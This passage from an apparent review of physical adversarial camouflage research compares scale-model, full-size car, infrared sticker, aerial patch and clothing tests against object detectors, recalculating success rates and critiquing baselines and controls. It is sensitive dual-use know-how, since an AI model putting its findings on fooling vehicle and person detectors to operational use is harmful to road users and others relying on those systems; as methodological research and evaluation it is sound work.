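blur in pixels ≈ aperture diameter × focal length in pixels × |1/d − 1/z|

Dividing both distances by 12 makes the blur 12 times as large. Suppose the example lens has an aperture of 8.6 millimeters (f/2.8) and focuses on the center of the 1:12 model, seen from the front at 2 meters. The near end, at 1.8 meters, has a blur of 1.9 pixels, compared with 0.16 pixels for the real car. Neither blur matters much once software has shrunk the image. But at 50 centimeters from a 1:24 model, the near end has a blur of 17 pixels, which is still almost 2 pixels after software shrinks the image to 640 pixels wide. Phones usually have smaller apertures and therefore less blur. Blur on the car removes detail from the pattern, so it probably makes the camouflage seem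 less effective. The effect of a blurred background is harder to predict.

Ink dots also stay the same size. At 300 dots per inch, they are 0.085 millimeters apart, which corresponds to 1 millimeter on a real car at a scale of 1:12. From 2 meters, one pixel of the example camera covers 0.5 millimeters of the model, so single dots are invisible. But an inkjet printer produces intermediate colors by mixing dots over a small area. In close photographs, that area can be wider than a pixel, and the camouflage would then lose detail and look weaker than on a real car.

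Whether a difference in gloss makes a pattern seem more or less effective on a model than on a real car depends on the materials. A highlight from the sun covers the same share of a model as of a real car in the same film, but reflections of lamps and nearby walls don't unless the tester moves those closer too. A matte model probably overstates how well a pattern would work in glossy paint. When Suryanto and colleagues simulated an earlier pattern, FCA, YOLOv3's average precision (AP) was 52.05 percent with the simple renderer used to design the pattern and 92.28 percent in a simulator with realistic reflections. They observed that reflections hid most of the pattern. A model with a shiny print would produce the opposite error if the real car had matte film. In the 2024 study with 1:12 models, the virtual car had a surface similar to the models' stickers, which brings the simulation closer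 to the models but not to a painted car.

The background has the least predictable effect in a scale-model test. Next to a 1:12 model, a 2-centimeter pebble looks like a 24-centimeter rock. Detectors are trained on photographs of cars on ordinary streets, so a strange setting may lower their confidence. But a bare tabletop has no clutter, which may make the car easier to find. Either effect could be stronger for the plain model or for the camouflaged one, so the direction of the bias is unknown. A tester can measure it by photographing both models again in front of a second background.

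### The 1:20 turntable test

Liu and colleagues filmed a 3D-printed 1:20 Chevrolet Impala on a turntable with a fixed phone camera. One turn took about 28 seconds at 30 frames per second, which gives about 840 frames, or one per 0.43 degrees of rotation. However, the published percentages are all consistent with a sample of only 88 frames. They filmed from elevations of 0 and 20 degrees. The paper doesn't give the camera's distance from the car, so readers can't calculate the equivalent distance for a full-size car.

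Six detectors processed the frames at a confidence threshold of 0.5. Liu and colleagues had optimized the texture against Faster R-CNN, so the results for the other five are black-box. They also tested a plain car and one with a random pattern, so each detector's misses can be split into three parts. In this table, the first column of numbers is the sum of the other three, in percentage points.

| Detector | Missed with camouflage | Missed on plain car | Added by random pattern | Added by optimization |
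|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 90.9 | 18.2 | 0.0 | 72.7 |
| YOLOv3 | 98.9 | 37.5 | 18.2 | 43.2 |
| SSD | 29.5 | 15.9 | −11.4 | 25.0 |
| DETR | 79.5 | 19.3 | 11.4 | 48.8 |
| DINO | 87.5 | 42.0 | 12.5 | 33.0 |
| DDQ | 85.2 | 21.6 | 7.9 | 55.7 |

The optimized texture clearly affected all six detectors, but much less than the raw miss rates suggest. DINO missed the camouflaged car in 87.5 percent of frames, but optimization accounts for only 33.0 percentage points of that. For YOLOv3, optimization accounts for less than half of the miss rate.

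The main weakness of the test is that the detectors often missed the model car even without camouflage. YOLOv3 found the plain model in only 62.5 percent of frames and DINO in 58.0 percent. Di and colleagues used six detectors, and none missed the plain Peugeot in more than 14.10 percent of photographs, although their lower confidence threshold of 0.25 made detection easier. YOLOv5 also had more trouble detecting their plain model car than the real one.

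It isn't clear why the baseline was so low. DINO is newer and generally more accurate than SSD, yet SSD found the plain model in 84.1 percent of frames. The shared confidence threshold of 0.5 may be one reason, since some detectors tend to give lower scores than others. The finish of the plain model may also have contributed. YOLOv3 found the car more often with the camouflage from the uncorrected map, and with another version of the texture (78.4 percent of frames), than it found the plain car. The shape, wheels and background were the same, so they can't be the only reason YOLOv3 missed the plain car so often.

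A weak baseline can make a camouflage look either less or more effective than it is. If the detector found the plain car in only 58.0 percent of frames, the camouflage can't reduce detections by more than 58.0 points. But if the detector was barely confident in many of those frames, a small drop in confidence can turn them into misses. The same drop would not cause a miss on a real car, which the detector might find with a confidence of 0.9.

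The value for SSD is negative because it found the car with the random pattern in 95.5 percent of frames, 11.4 points more often than the plain car. Either the random pattern made the car easier to find, or the recordings differed in some other way. An effect of about 10 points in this test therefore isn't good evidence that a pattern works.

### Tests at 1:24

Li and colleagues compared a plain 1:24 Audi with versions in five adversarial patterns, including their own. They took 100 photographs of each version with a phone, at three unspecified distances in three environments. If they spread the photographs evenly, they took about 11 of each version for each combination of distance and environment.

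In their clean baseline, the plain scale model had an AP@0.5 of 0.930 with SSD, 0.985 with DETR and 0.995 with both YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN. A small model is therefore not necessarily hard to detect, although AP can't be compared directly with the percentages from the turntable. With their own pattern, AP fell to 0.263 for SSD, 0.315 for DETR, 0.442 for YOLOv5 and 0.529 for Faster R-CNN. They didn't photograph a scale model with a random pattern.

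The 2025 study *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* tested 1:24 scale models of the Audi E-Tron at three camera elevations and three distances. It graphs the results, averaging each elevation over a full circle around the car. As in its simulations, the camouflage was least effective from low angles. AP also fell as the camera moved away. The study suggests that the detector itself gets worse at longer range, and that even the tires become harder to detect. If so, some of the drop in AP would also occur without the camouflage, so each distance needs its own baseline from a plain car.

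### What models are good for

The best reason to use scale models is that researchers can compare many patterns under nearly the same conditions. The 2024 study photographed seven 1:12 cars from four elevations, two distances and every 15 degrees around the car, in sunlight, shadow and darkness, for a total of 4 × 2 × 24 × 3 = 576 photographs of each car. Di and colleagues needed about a week to have one film made and fitted. At that rate, six camouflages on a real car would take about six weeks, during which the weather would change.

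A turntable also lets the tester easily photograph the plain and the camouflaged model from the same angle, minutes apart. Such matched pairs are hard to get outdoors. If the result looks odd, the tester can repeat the whole test in an afternoon.

Projection makes it even faster to change patterns, because nothing has to be printed. In the 2026 test with projected patterns, the detector missed every camouflaged model car, an attack success rate of 100 percent. The study didn't report AP because it had too few physical images for a reliable value. The test doesn't include the color errors of a printed texture.

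A model test is more reliable for ranking patterns than for predicting how often a detector will miss a real car. The ranking can still depend on the detector. On the turntable, the texture by Liu and colleagues was the most effective against five detectors, but DINO found the car less often with FCA (5.7 percent of frames) than with their texture (12.5 percent). The ranking may also change at full size if one pattern relies on fine detail, because blur and ink dots affect fine detail more than large shapes.

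The success rate itself is much less likely to carry over to a real car. The camouflage that Di and colleagues tested lowered YOLOv5's precision by 52 percentage points on their scale model but by only 5 on the real car.

### What to report

A report on a model test should include the scale, the equivalent full-size distance, the camera height and the clean baseline. For the 1:12 example, it could say that the lens was 2 meters from the center of the 1:12 model (24 meters at full size) and 12.5 centimeters above the ground (1.5 meters at full size). Readers can then check whether a real camera would have that viewpoint. If the test includes several distances or heights, each needs its own entry.

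Each detector should have its own clean baseline, because the average over the six detectors on the turntable would be 74 percent, which would hide DINO's 58.0 percent. It is best to measure the baselines before printing any camouflage. If a detector misses the plain model in 40 of 100 photographs, the tester can still try another background, a lower camera or a more detailed model.

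## Testing on full-size cars

Results from model cars predict little about real cars, so researchers need to cover a real car and photograph it. In a study published in March 2026, Di and colleagues put a texture already tested in simulation and on a 1:24 model onto a Peugeot 307 sedan. Other researchers have tried partial patterns, infrared stickers and roof patches on real cars, with results ranging from no effect to a success rate above 90 percent.

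### Fitting the texture to a different car

An earlier study by Cai, Di and others had optimized the texture for another car, so the team had to refit it to the Peugeot. They matched the hoods, doors, roofs and trunks of the two cars, then scaled, turned and shifted the pattern for each part separately. A point (x, y) in one part moves to:

(x′, y′) = s × R(θ) × (x, y) + (t_x, t_y)

Here s is the scale factor, R(θ) is a rotation by θ, and t_x and t_y are the shifts. If a door is 110 centimeters wide on the first car and 99 on the second, s is 0.9 for that door. The hood may need a different factor, in which case shapes that ran across the gap between hood and door no longer line up. To hide these breaks, the team used Poisson blending, which preserves the contrasts inside each part but shifts its colors until they match at the boundary. As a result, some colors are no longer the ones the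 optimization chose.

The artwork was also far too small for a full-size car. Enlarging it from 1:24 scale means that software has to fill the area of 576 pixels (24 × 24) from each original pixel. Di and colleagues first enlarged the image by ordinary interpolation, then sharpened it with SwinIR, a neural network that restores detail in blurred or enlarged pictures. SwinIR adds detail that would look plausible in an ordinary photograph, but that detail may not affect a detector in the same way as the original pattern.

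### The photographs and the six detectors

The team parked the car facing north, south, east and west, so that the sun lit a different side each time. For each heading they photographed the car while walking around it at a close and a far distance, and they took more pictures from a rooftop about two stories up. This produced 394 daytime photographs in total across the plain and camouflaged versions. They analyzed later evening and drone pictures separately. They give neither the distances in meters nor the number of photographs of each version. If the split was even, one photograph changes the result for its version by about half a percentage point.

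All six detectors used publicly available weights trained on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. SSD and the three versions of YOLO (YOLOv5, YOLOv8 and YOLO11) predict all their boxes in a single pass. Faster R-CNN first proposes regions that might contain an object and then classifies each one. RT-DETR is built on a transformer, a network that can relate distant parts of an image. The table gives the results in percent and the change in miss rate in percentage points.

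| Detector | AP@0.5, plain | AP@0.5, camouflaged | Miss rate, plain | Miss rate, camouflaged | Change in miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 98.80 | 94.06 | 3.87 | 17.00 | +13.13 |
| YOLOv8 | 98.67 | 95.93 | 4.66 | 10.50 | +5.84 |
| YOLO11 | 99.04 | 97.21 | 4.39 | 7.35 | +2.96 |
| RT-DETR | 99.50 | 98.43 | 0.00 | 2.50 | +2.50 |
| SSD | 99.50 | 98.50 | 14.10 | 12.70 | −1.40 |
| Faster R-CNN | 97.40 | 92.00 | 13.60 | 10.40 | −3.20 |

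The camouflage worked best against YOLOv5, which still detected the car in 83 percent of cases. The miss rate rose by an average of 3.3 percentage points across the six detectors. If the photographs were split evenly, the 2.50-point rise for RT-DETR would amount to about five photographs.

Faster R-CNN had the largest fall in AP, 5.40 points, but it missed the camouflaged car less often than the plain one. The two measures can give opposite results because AP, unlike the miss rate, also reflects wrong boxes and boxes below the confidence threshold of 0.25.

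### Simulation, scale model and real car

Di and colleagues compare the Peugeot results with those from simulation and the scale model for three of the detectors. The table shows the YOLOv5 results, with the plain car's score before each arrow and the camouflaged car's score after it. The last column is a stricter form of AP, averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, so it also penalizes boxes that fit the car loosely.

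| Setting | Miss rate | Precision | AP@0.5–0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 28.78 → 59.50 | 78.39 → 52.12 | 59.52 → 23.31 |
| Scale model | 31.56 → 19.84 | 97.40 → 45.13 | 63.40 → 46.81 |
| Peugeot | 3.87 → 17.00 | 98.83 → 93.44 | 88.10 → 86.14 |

The apparent gap between simulation and real-world tests depends on the metric. By miss rate, the camouflage was most effective in simulation (up 30.72 points), less effective on the real car (up 13.13) and counterproductive on the scale model (down 11.72). By precision, it was most effective on the scale model. By the stricter AP, its effect was largest in simulation, smaller on the scale model and smallest on the real car.

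Turning the percentages into counts helps explain the odd result for the model. Precision and miss rate together determine how many wrong boxes the detector drew for every 100 cars, provided that both come from the same confidence threshold:

wrong boxes = cars found × (1 / precision − 1)

On the plain model, YOLOv5 found 68 of 100 cars and drew about 2 wrong boxes. With the camouflage, it found 80 and drew about 97 wrong boxes. On the Peugeot, the camouflage lowered the number of cars found from 96 to 83 per 100 and raised the number of wrong boxes only from about 1 to 6. The camouflage on the model mostly added boxes instead of removing them, probably because YOLOv5 normally removes duplicate boxes only within a class, so a car can keep its correct "car" box and also get one labeled, for example, "suitcase". Whether this counts as a successful attack depends on the application. A system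 that brakes for any car would still have braked, but one that keeps an inventory of objects would have had roughly one false entry per picture.

The other two detectors behaved differently. This table gives the change in miss rate, in percentage points.

| Detector | Simulation | Scale model | Peugeot |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | +30.72 | −11.72 | +13.13 |
| YOLOv8 | +34.00 | +7.63 | +5.84 |
| RT-DETR | +50.18 | +30.00 | +2.50 |

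Di and colleagues summarize the camouflage's loss of effect from simulation to the real car as approximately 60 percent. That figure is for YOLOv5, which had the smallest loss, at 57 percent. The effect shrank by 83 percent for YOLOv8 and by 95 percent for RT-DETR.

The order of the detectors also reversed, with RT-DETR affected most in simulation and least on the Peugeot. This is hard to reconcile with two explanations suggested in the paper. The first is that RT-DETR resisted the camouflage because transformers rely more on an object's overall shape than on local texture. But the same kind of network missed 63 percent of camouflaged cars both in simulation and on the scale model, where the overall shape was just as visible. The second is that the effect shrank from YOLOv5 to YOLOv8 to YOLO11 because the texture was optimized against YOLOv3, an older relative. If similarity to YOLOv3 were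 the main reason, the camouflage should also have affected YOLOv5 more than YOLOv8 in simulation, but it affected YOLOv5 slightly less. The newer versions may just be better at detecting real cars in real photographs, whatever covers them.

### Which explanations the data can test

The study compares a plain and a camouflaged Peugeot outdoors, and compares the Peugeot with two earlier settings. The outdoor comparison changes both the car's surface and the date. The other changes the car, print size, light, background and camera positions all at once.

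Refitting the texture to a different car, the Peugeot, may have damaged the pattern. Trying the refitted texture on a simulated Peugeot would test this directly, but Di and colleagues report no such test. If the miss rate in simulation were already close to 17 percent, the refitting would explain most of the loss. If it were close to 60 percent, the cause would have to lie in the printing or the outdoor conditions.

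They also suspect that enlarging the artwork blurred the pattern. Enlargement alone is a weak explanation for the difference between the model and the real car, because the picture and the car are both 24 times larger, so each door has the same amount of detail. From 24 times as far away, the real car would look as sharp as the model. The blur would matter only if the photographer stood closer to the Peugeot relative to its size, or if the sharpening changed the pattern itself.

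The plain and camouflaged photographs were taken about a week apart. If the second session had easier light or a plainer background, it would hide part of the camouflage's effect, and harder conditions would exaggerate it. The negative values for SSD and Faster R-CNN are only weak evidence that the second session was easier, because the film itself may have made the car stand out. RT-DETR's results don't help here, because it detected the car in every plain photograph and easier conditions could not have improved on that. A second plain car parked in the same place during both sessions would have shown how much the conditions alone changed the scores.

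Without a test of a random wrap, nobody can tell how much of the 13.13-point effect on YOLOv5 came from the optimized pattern and how much any unusual film would have caused. In Liu and colleagues' turntable test, a random pattern alone raised YOLOv3's miss rate by 18.2 points, more than the whole effect on the Peugeot, but lowered SSD's by 11.4. The optimized pattern on the Peugeot may therefore have had a smaller or larger effect than the 13.13 points in the table.

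Di and colleagues also suggest that training on a dataset as large and varied as COCO makes detectors robust. This can't explain the whole gap if the detectors used in simulation had the same weights. It could still explain part of it, because COCO contains photographs, not renderings. YOLOv5 missed 28.78 percent of the plain cars in simulation but only 3.87 percent outdoors, so its confidence was probably lower on the rendered cars even without camouflage. A smaller drop in confidence would then have been enough to cause a miss.

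Reporting the average confidence for the plain and the camouflaged car would be a simple addition to any such test, and would reveal a drop in confidence that may not show up in the miss rate or AP. A camouflage could lower the confidence in every photograph without changing the miss rate, as long as no score fell below the threshold. AP would hardly change either, because it depends on the order of the boxes, and with almost no wrong boxes there is little to reorder. Di and colleagues give one example of a drop in confidence but no average.

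Whatever the explanation, the six detectors found the wrapped Peugeot between 83 and 97.5 percent of the time under the conditions of that session. This is strong evidence that this film did not hide this car, but much weaker evidence about the method that produced the texture, because a better-fitting film or a different car might have given another result.

### The 2020 tests on a Volvo and a Volkswagen

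Di and colleagues describe their study as the first attempt to measure the effect of full-coverage adversarial camouflage on a real vehicle. However, they don't cite *Universal Physical Camouflage Attacks on Object Detectors*, in which Huang, Gao and colleagues reported results for two real cars in 2020.

The test cars were a champagne-colored Volvo XC60 and a white Volkswagen Tiguan. The patterns left the windows, lights and tires uncovered so that the cars could still be driven. The tests used 120 photographs taken in five places, from 8 to 12 meters away and up to 45 degrees to either side, and video recorded from the same angles. The detector recognized the uncamouflaged car every time. It recognized the camouflaged car in 29 of the 120 photographs (24 percent) and in 120 of 453 video frames (26 percent).

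These results were measured on camouflaged full-size cars six years before the Peugeot test, so the Peugeot study's claim to be first can hold only for full coverage. Huang and colleagues state which parts they left uncovered but not how much of the remaining bodywork they covered. The later study clearly adds photographs from all around the car and a comparison of six detectors.

The effect in 2020 was also far larger, at 76 points in the photographs. Several choices favored the attack. Huang and colleagues designed their patterns against Faster R-CNN and most likely used the same detector to score the cars, which would make the result white-box. Their confidence threshold was 0.5, twice that used for the Peugeot, so a smaller drop in confidence was enough for a miss. The camera also never went behind the car.

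The limited range of angles may matter most. When Liu and colleagues reproduced the method on their 1:20 model and filmed a full turn, Faster R-CNN found the car in 70.5 percent of frames, compared with 81.8 percent for the plain model, a drop of about 11 points instead of 76. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of angle, because the scale, the printed pattern and the exact version of the detector may also have differed. It does show that the 24 percent figure should not be read as a result for the whole car.

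Huang and colleagues included a useful control in their tests on people by also dressing them in patterns made from ordinary pictures. Those patterns lowered detection by at most 2 points. They report no equivalent control for the cars.

### Infrared stickers on two Mercedes cars

In *Infrared Adversarial Car Stickers*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2024) achieved the strongest result on real cars, against a detector that uses a thermal camera, which records heat radiation instead of visible light. They cut five stickers from plain aluminum film, 0.08 millimeters thick, into computed shapes and spread them over the doors, roof, hood and rear.

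The stickers work because aluminum emits little heat radiation. A surface's emissivity is the share of the maximum possible radiation that it gives off at its temperature, and it is about 0.8 for a car body and 0.1 for the film. What a surface doesn't emit, it reflects from its surroundings. With temperatures in kelvin, the radiation that reaches the camera is proportional to:

emissivity × T⁴ + (1 − emissivity) × T_surroundings⁴

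If a car door is at 37 °C and reflects surroundings at 17 °C, a camera that doesn't correct for emissivity shows the paint at about 33 °C and the film at about 19 °C, although both are at 37 °C. The film therefore appears as a dark shape on a bright car.

Zhu and colleagues used two Mercedes-Benz A200L cars, one black and one white, on a sunny day of about 25 °C. They tested the adversarial stickers, randomly cut stickers and no stickers one after the other on the same car. They recorded 30 videos of around two minutes in open-air and underground parking lots and took 3,688 images from them. The test is white-box because they used the same detector, a Faster R-CNN adapted to thermal images, to design the stickers. They counted a car as detected if a box had a confidence of at least 0.6 and an IoU of at least 0.5. The table gives the attack success rates in percent. The last column is the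 rate for the adversarial stickers minus the rate for the random ones, in percentage points.

| Setting | No stickers | Random stickers | Adversarial stickers | Added by optimization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 2.10 | 18.26 | 96.31 | 78.05 |
| 1:24 model | 19.08 | 35.37 | 84.86 | 49.49 |
| Real cars, engine running | 0.66 | 6.21 | 91.49 | 85.28 |
| Real cars, engine off for an hour | 1.86 | 5.72 | 88.42 | 82.70 |

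This design settles most of the questions that the Peugeot test leaves open. The detector almost never missed the plain car, and random stickers added less than 6 points, so neither ordinary misses nor the sticker material can explain the result. Nearly all of the effect must come from the shapes and positions of the stickers.

The results on the scale model again differed from those on the real cars. Zhu and colleagues heated the model with hot water to imitate a running engine, but the detector still missed it in 19.08 percent of cases without stickers. The raw success rate was only 7 percentage points lower on the model than on the real cars, but the part due to optimization was 36 points lower.

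The raw success rate fell by less than 5 points from simulation to the real cars, and the part due to optimization rose. Several differences from the Peugeot test probably contributed. The team built its simulated car from thermal photographs of a real A200L, so it didn't have to refit the stickers to another shape. Each sticker is a single dark area with an outline, so there were no colors to lose in printing. The real test also had an easier range of views, because the camera stood on a tripod between 1 and 2 meters high, whereas the simulated camera looked from every height up to directly overhead.

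The paper's abstract also gives success rates of 73.35 to 95.80 percent against six detectors not used in the design. These figures come from simulation, although they appear directly after the result for the real cars. In the street tests, Zhu and colleagues evaluated only Faster R-CNN.

The stickers show that a pattern can hide a full-size car from a detector at many angles. They provide little evidence about printed camouflage in visible light, because that camouflage depends on many colors and sunlight changes all of them.

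### Roof patches filmed from above

Aerial tests use patches instead of full coverage, but they are among the few with real cars. Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, printed patterns on coated paper and put them on the roofs of a gray, a white and a blue car, or on the ground around them. They report the average objectness score with the patch divided by the average without it, where objectness is YOLOv3's estimate of how likely a box is to contain any object. A ratio of 0.343 would lower a score of 0.9 to 0.31, which is a miss at a threshold of 0.5 but a detection at 0.25, so converting the ratio into a success rate requires the individual scores.

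The ratios ranged from 0.197 to 0.748. For the same white car with a roof patch in sunlight, the ratio was 0.285 on a side street and 0.746 in a car park, where Du and colleagues used a patch optimized for that location. Testing one car in one location would have missed much of this variation. The designs also ranked differently outdoors. When the team pasted the patterns into photographs, strips around the car lowered the score by 81 percent, compared with 71 percent for a roof patch. With printed patterns in sunlight, the roof patch was clearly better on both cars where the team tried both designs.

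*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) repeats physical results from the earlier study by Du and colleagues. Its table of results for a gray, a white and a blue car cites that study and gives the same ratios. Its total of 5,225 frames for the side street also matches the earlier study's 4,699 frames with patches plus 526 without. A review should count these physical results as one test.

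Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) concluded in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* that the printed patches they tested were entirely ineffective. They drove a Jeep Wrangler around a property in the California desert while a drone filmed it in 22 video sequences, mostly from 400 feet (about 120 meters). They then scored the footage with four versions of Faster R-CNN.

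This failure has several possible causes. The sun produced glare, the Jeep raised clouds of dust, and trees sometimes hid part of it, all of which distorted the patches but also made the Jeep harder to detect. None of the four detectors had been trained on images of that site. Hartnett and colleagues also judged some results by eye and did not vary conditions systematically. Their study is still useful, because researchers who propose a new attack have little reason to publish a failed test, but it doesn't prove that such patches never work.

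### Cost and logistics

Researchers who present new camouflage methods still rarely test them on real cars. *R-PGA* (2026) uses a 1:24 model and reports about 1,200 photographs for each method, three times as many as Di and colleagues took of the plain and wrapped Peugeot combined. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization Framework* reports physical success rates of 65.71 to 72.76 percent on a 1:18 model, depending on the detector family.

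Stickers take much less work than a wrap. Zhu and colleagues made each sticker in about 13 minutes for about 20 cents, so a set of five takes about an hour and costs about one dollar. They could easily cut a random set as well and swap the sets on the same car. A random wrap for the Peugeot would have required a second film and another week. For aerial tests, Du and colleagues cite the weather, aviation approval and staff availability as reasons for not testing every combination of car, light and movement.

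A team that can afford two wraps gains more from a random pattern than from a second adversarial one. It could photograph the car plain, then with the random wrap, then with the camouflage, and then plain again after removing the film. At the pace of the Peugeot test, this would take a little over two weeks. The two plain sessions would show how much the scores change with the weather and season alone. If YOLOv5 missed the plain car in 4 percent of photographs at the start and 12 percent at the end, a 13-point increase with the camouflage would be much weaker evidence of an effect than if both figures were 4 percent.

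A team that can afford only one wrap can still photograph the plain car before the wrap goes on and after it comes off. It can also park a second, plain car of the same model nearby throughout, at the same angle to the sun, and photograph both from matching positions. The second car lets the team measure the effect of the date and only has to be borrowed, but it doesn't replace the random pattern.

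## Testing clothing on people

Clothing is the cheapest way to test adversarial camouflage at full size. A team needs only a few meters of printed cloth and a tailor, so it can skip the scale model and afford a second garment with a random pattern. Testing is difficult, though, because a garment has no fixed shape. It creases at the waist and elbows, swings as the wearer walks and hangs differently on every body. Arms, bags and long hair hide parts of the pattern, and it usually doesn't cover the head, hands or shoes.

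### The usual procedure

Many tests resemble the one that Hu and colleagues ran in 2022. Three people stood 2 meters from a camera mounted 1.38 meters above the ground and slowly turned in a circle, once in a laboratory and once on a brick walkway. The team took 32 frames from each video, about one every 11 degrees, and labeled them by hand, which gave 192 images per garment. Testing ordinary clothes and a random pattern as well brings the total to 18 short videos, which a team could probably record in a day or two.

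Filming the wearer during a slow turn shows every side of them equally, but the cloth hardly moves. Xu and colleagues filmed people walking, which is closer to surveillance footage, but the mix of viewing angles then depends on where people walk. The same garment can score differently in the two kinds of test.

Scoring single frames also ignores how detections are spread over time. If a camera records 30 frames per second and the attack success rate (ASR) is 90 percent, the detector still finds the wearer three times per second on average. Zhou and colleagues therefore score whole videos. For each video, they calculate the share of frames in which the detector fails, then average these shares so that long and short videos count equally. They also report the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the mean confidence in the frames where the detector was most confident.

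Suppose a detector misses the wearer in 90 of 100 frames in each of two videos. In the other ten frames, its confidence is 0.55 in the first video and 0.95 in the second. The ASR is 90 percent for both, but the CVaR over the top tenth of frames is 0.55 for the first and 0.95 for the second. If an operator raised the threshold to 0.6, the detector would miss the first wearer in every frame but still detect the second in ten.

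### From the 2019 T-shirt to the 2023 camouflage

To test their T-shirt physically, Xu and colleagues recorded 24 videos (928 frames) with an iPhone X. Each video showed two or three people, one of them wearing the shirt. At the confidence threshold of 0.7, both detectors found more than 97 percent of people in normal clothes. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in percent when each shirt was tested on the detector it was designed to fool.

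| Detector | Digital | Indoors | Outdoors | New scenes | All physical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 74 | 64 | 47 | 59 | 57 |
| Faster R-CNN | 61 | 50 | 42 | 48 | 47 |

Outdoors, the attack success rate was 27 percentage points lower than in the digital test for YOLOv2 and 19 points lower for Faster R-CNN. The paper reports a drop of around 10 percent in all physical scenarios, but that is correct only indoors.

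Printing and sunlight may not explain all of the 27-point gap. The digital test used the same detector, image size and type of movement as the physical test, with the pattern pasted onto videos of people in a checkerboard shirt. But the 74 percent covers indoor and outdoor videos together, and the paper gives no digital result for outdoor videos alone. The physical outdoor videos behind the 47 percent also came from a single street that was not in the digital test. In further videos with five new people, the shirt did better at other outdoor locations, succeeding in 65 percent of frames in a parking lot and 54 percent at a busy crossroad.

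Hu and colleagues found no consistent drop in ASR outdoors. Mean ASR for their T-shirts fell from 77.1 percent indoors to 71.4 percent outdoors against YOLOv2, and from 76.4 to 63.8 percent against YOLOv3. Against Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN, it was 3.6 and 4.6 points higher outdoors, respectively. The T-shirt's score in their comparison with a dress and a skirt is identical to its indoor score, so that comparison probably used only the indoor videos.

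That study's digital results are average precision (AP) values for pasted patches and its physical results are ASRs for a whole T-shirt, so one can't be subtracted from the other. In the digital test, the attack was stronger against YOLOv2 (AP of 0.362) than against Faster R-CNN (0.419), but on real T-shirts it was stronger against Faster R-CNN (mean ASR of 93.0 percent) than against YOLOv2 (74.3 percent).

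Hu and colleagues also tested the real T-shirts on detectors other than the ones they were designed against. The shirt designed against YOLOv2 had a mean attack success rate (ASR) of zero on Faster R-CNN, while the shirt designed against Faster R-CNN reached 61.7 percent on YOLOv2.

*Physically Realizable Natural-Looking Clothing Textures Evade Person Detectors via 3D Modeling* used nearly the same procedure in 2023, with three actors at 3 meters wearing T-shirts and trousers instead of T-shirts alone. The ASR on Faster R-CNN was 99.36 percent in simulation and 85.94 percent on the actors. This is one of the better-matched pairs, because both tests used the same detector and the same two thresholds and covered a full circle. But the simulation varied the size of the person in the image, while the actors stood at a fixed distance. The ASR was 85.42 percent outdoors and 86.46 percent indoors,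 a difference of one frame out of 96.

The 2023 study also changed the scoring rule. Under the usual IoU requirement of 0.5, an attack counts as successful even when the detector draws a confident "person" box, if that box is much too large or too small. The study treats this as too generous and lowers the requirement to 0.1. In simulation, the change made little difference to the ASR of the study's own pattern, but the ASR of the 2022 texture on Faster R-CNN fell from 99.98 to 21.73 percent, because in about 78 percent of the images the detector had drawn a poorly fitting box on the person. Hu and colleagues scored their real T-shirts at 0.5, so some of their successes may also have been detections with poorly fitting boxes.

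### Tests since 2025

Zhang and colleagues filmed two actors turning at a distance of 4 meters. Their published percentages all fit a sample of 128 frames. If that was the sample size, the 96.09 percent result for the undefended Faster R-CNN corresponds to 123 frames. They also designed one shirt and pair of trousers to work against three versions of the detector at once. This outfit also reached 96.09 percent on the undefended detector, and between 64.84 and 98.44 percent when they added nine defenses one at a time.

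They describe the physical results as mostly consistent with the digital ones, but two defenses worked much better on the real clothes than in simulation. One, local gradients smoothing, weakens parts of the image where colors change abruptly. Against clothes designed for the undefended detector, the detector with this defense had an AP of only 0.87 percent in simulation, but it found the wearer of the real clothes in about 72 percent of frames. The other defense, based on how irregular the pixels are, had an AP of 1.72 percent in simulation and found the real wearer in 75 percent of frames. Photographs of real cloth may contain sharper local contrasts than the renderings, which would make the pattern easier for these defenses to locate, but the study doesn't test this.

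Zhu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test for *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern*, a paper presented at the computer vision conference CVPR. Their shirt and trousers combine printed cloth with aluminum film to defeat systems that use an ordinary and a thermal camera together. Five volunteers appeared in groups of two to four, indoors and outdoors, from morning to nightfall and at distances of 2 to 15 meters. The team recorded 116 videos and took one pair of images per second from them, 5,220 pairs in total.

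The average attack success rate (ASR) was 99.6 percent in simulation and 71.0 percent on the volunteers, with the same detectors and thresholds. Both tests covered all viewing angles, but only the physical test included groups of people, who can block one another from the camera's view. The 71.0 percent looks worse than the results of Zhang and colleagues or the 2023 study, but the test conditions were harder and more varied.

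For the August 2026 paper *AdvTiles*, Wang and colleagues simulated a person in sun, rain, dusk and night and measured an attack success rate (ASR) of 97.5 percent on YOLOv5. They present their physical results in a graph, which shows an ASR above 90 percent at most viewing angles. The average could be below 90 percent if the pattern did badly at the other angles, so a drop from 97.5 percent can't be calculated. The main paper doesn't report how many people wore the clothes, how many frames the graph is based on or which detector was used.

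The next table compares the studies. The last two columns give the ASR in percent, and a dash marks a value missing from the main paper.

| Study | Wearers | Distance | Confidence threshold | IoU | Detector | Digital | Physical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | – | varied | 0.7 | – | YOLOv2 | 74 | 57 |
| Hu and colleagues | 3 | 2 m | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.5 | YOLOv2 | AP only | 74.3 |
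| 2023 study | 3 | 3 m | 0.5 | 0.1 | Faster R-CNN | 99.36 | 85.94 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2 | 4 m | 0.5 | 0.5 | Faster R-CNN | AP only | 96.09 |
| Zhu and colleagues | 5 | 2 to 15 m | 0.6 | 0.5 | average of five results | 99.6 | 71.0 |
| Wang and colleagues | – | varied | – | – | YOLOv5 (digital) | 97.5 | above 90 at most angles |

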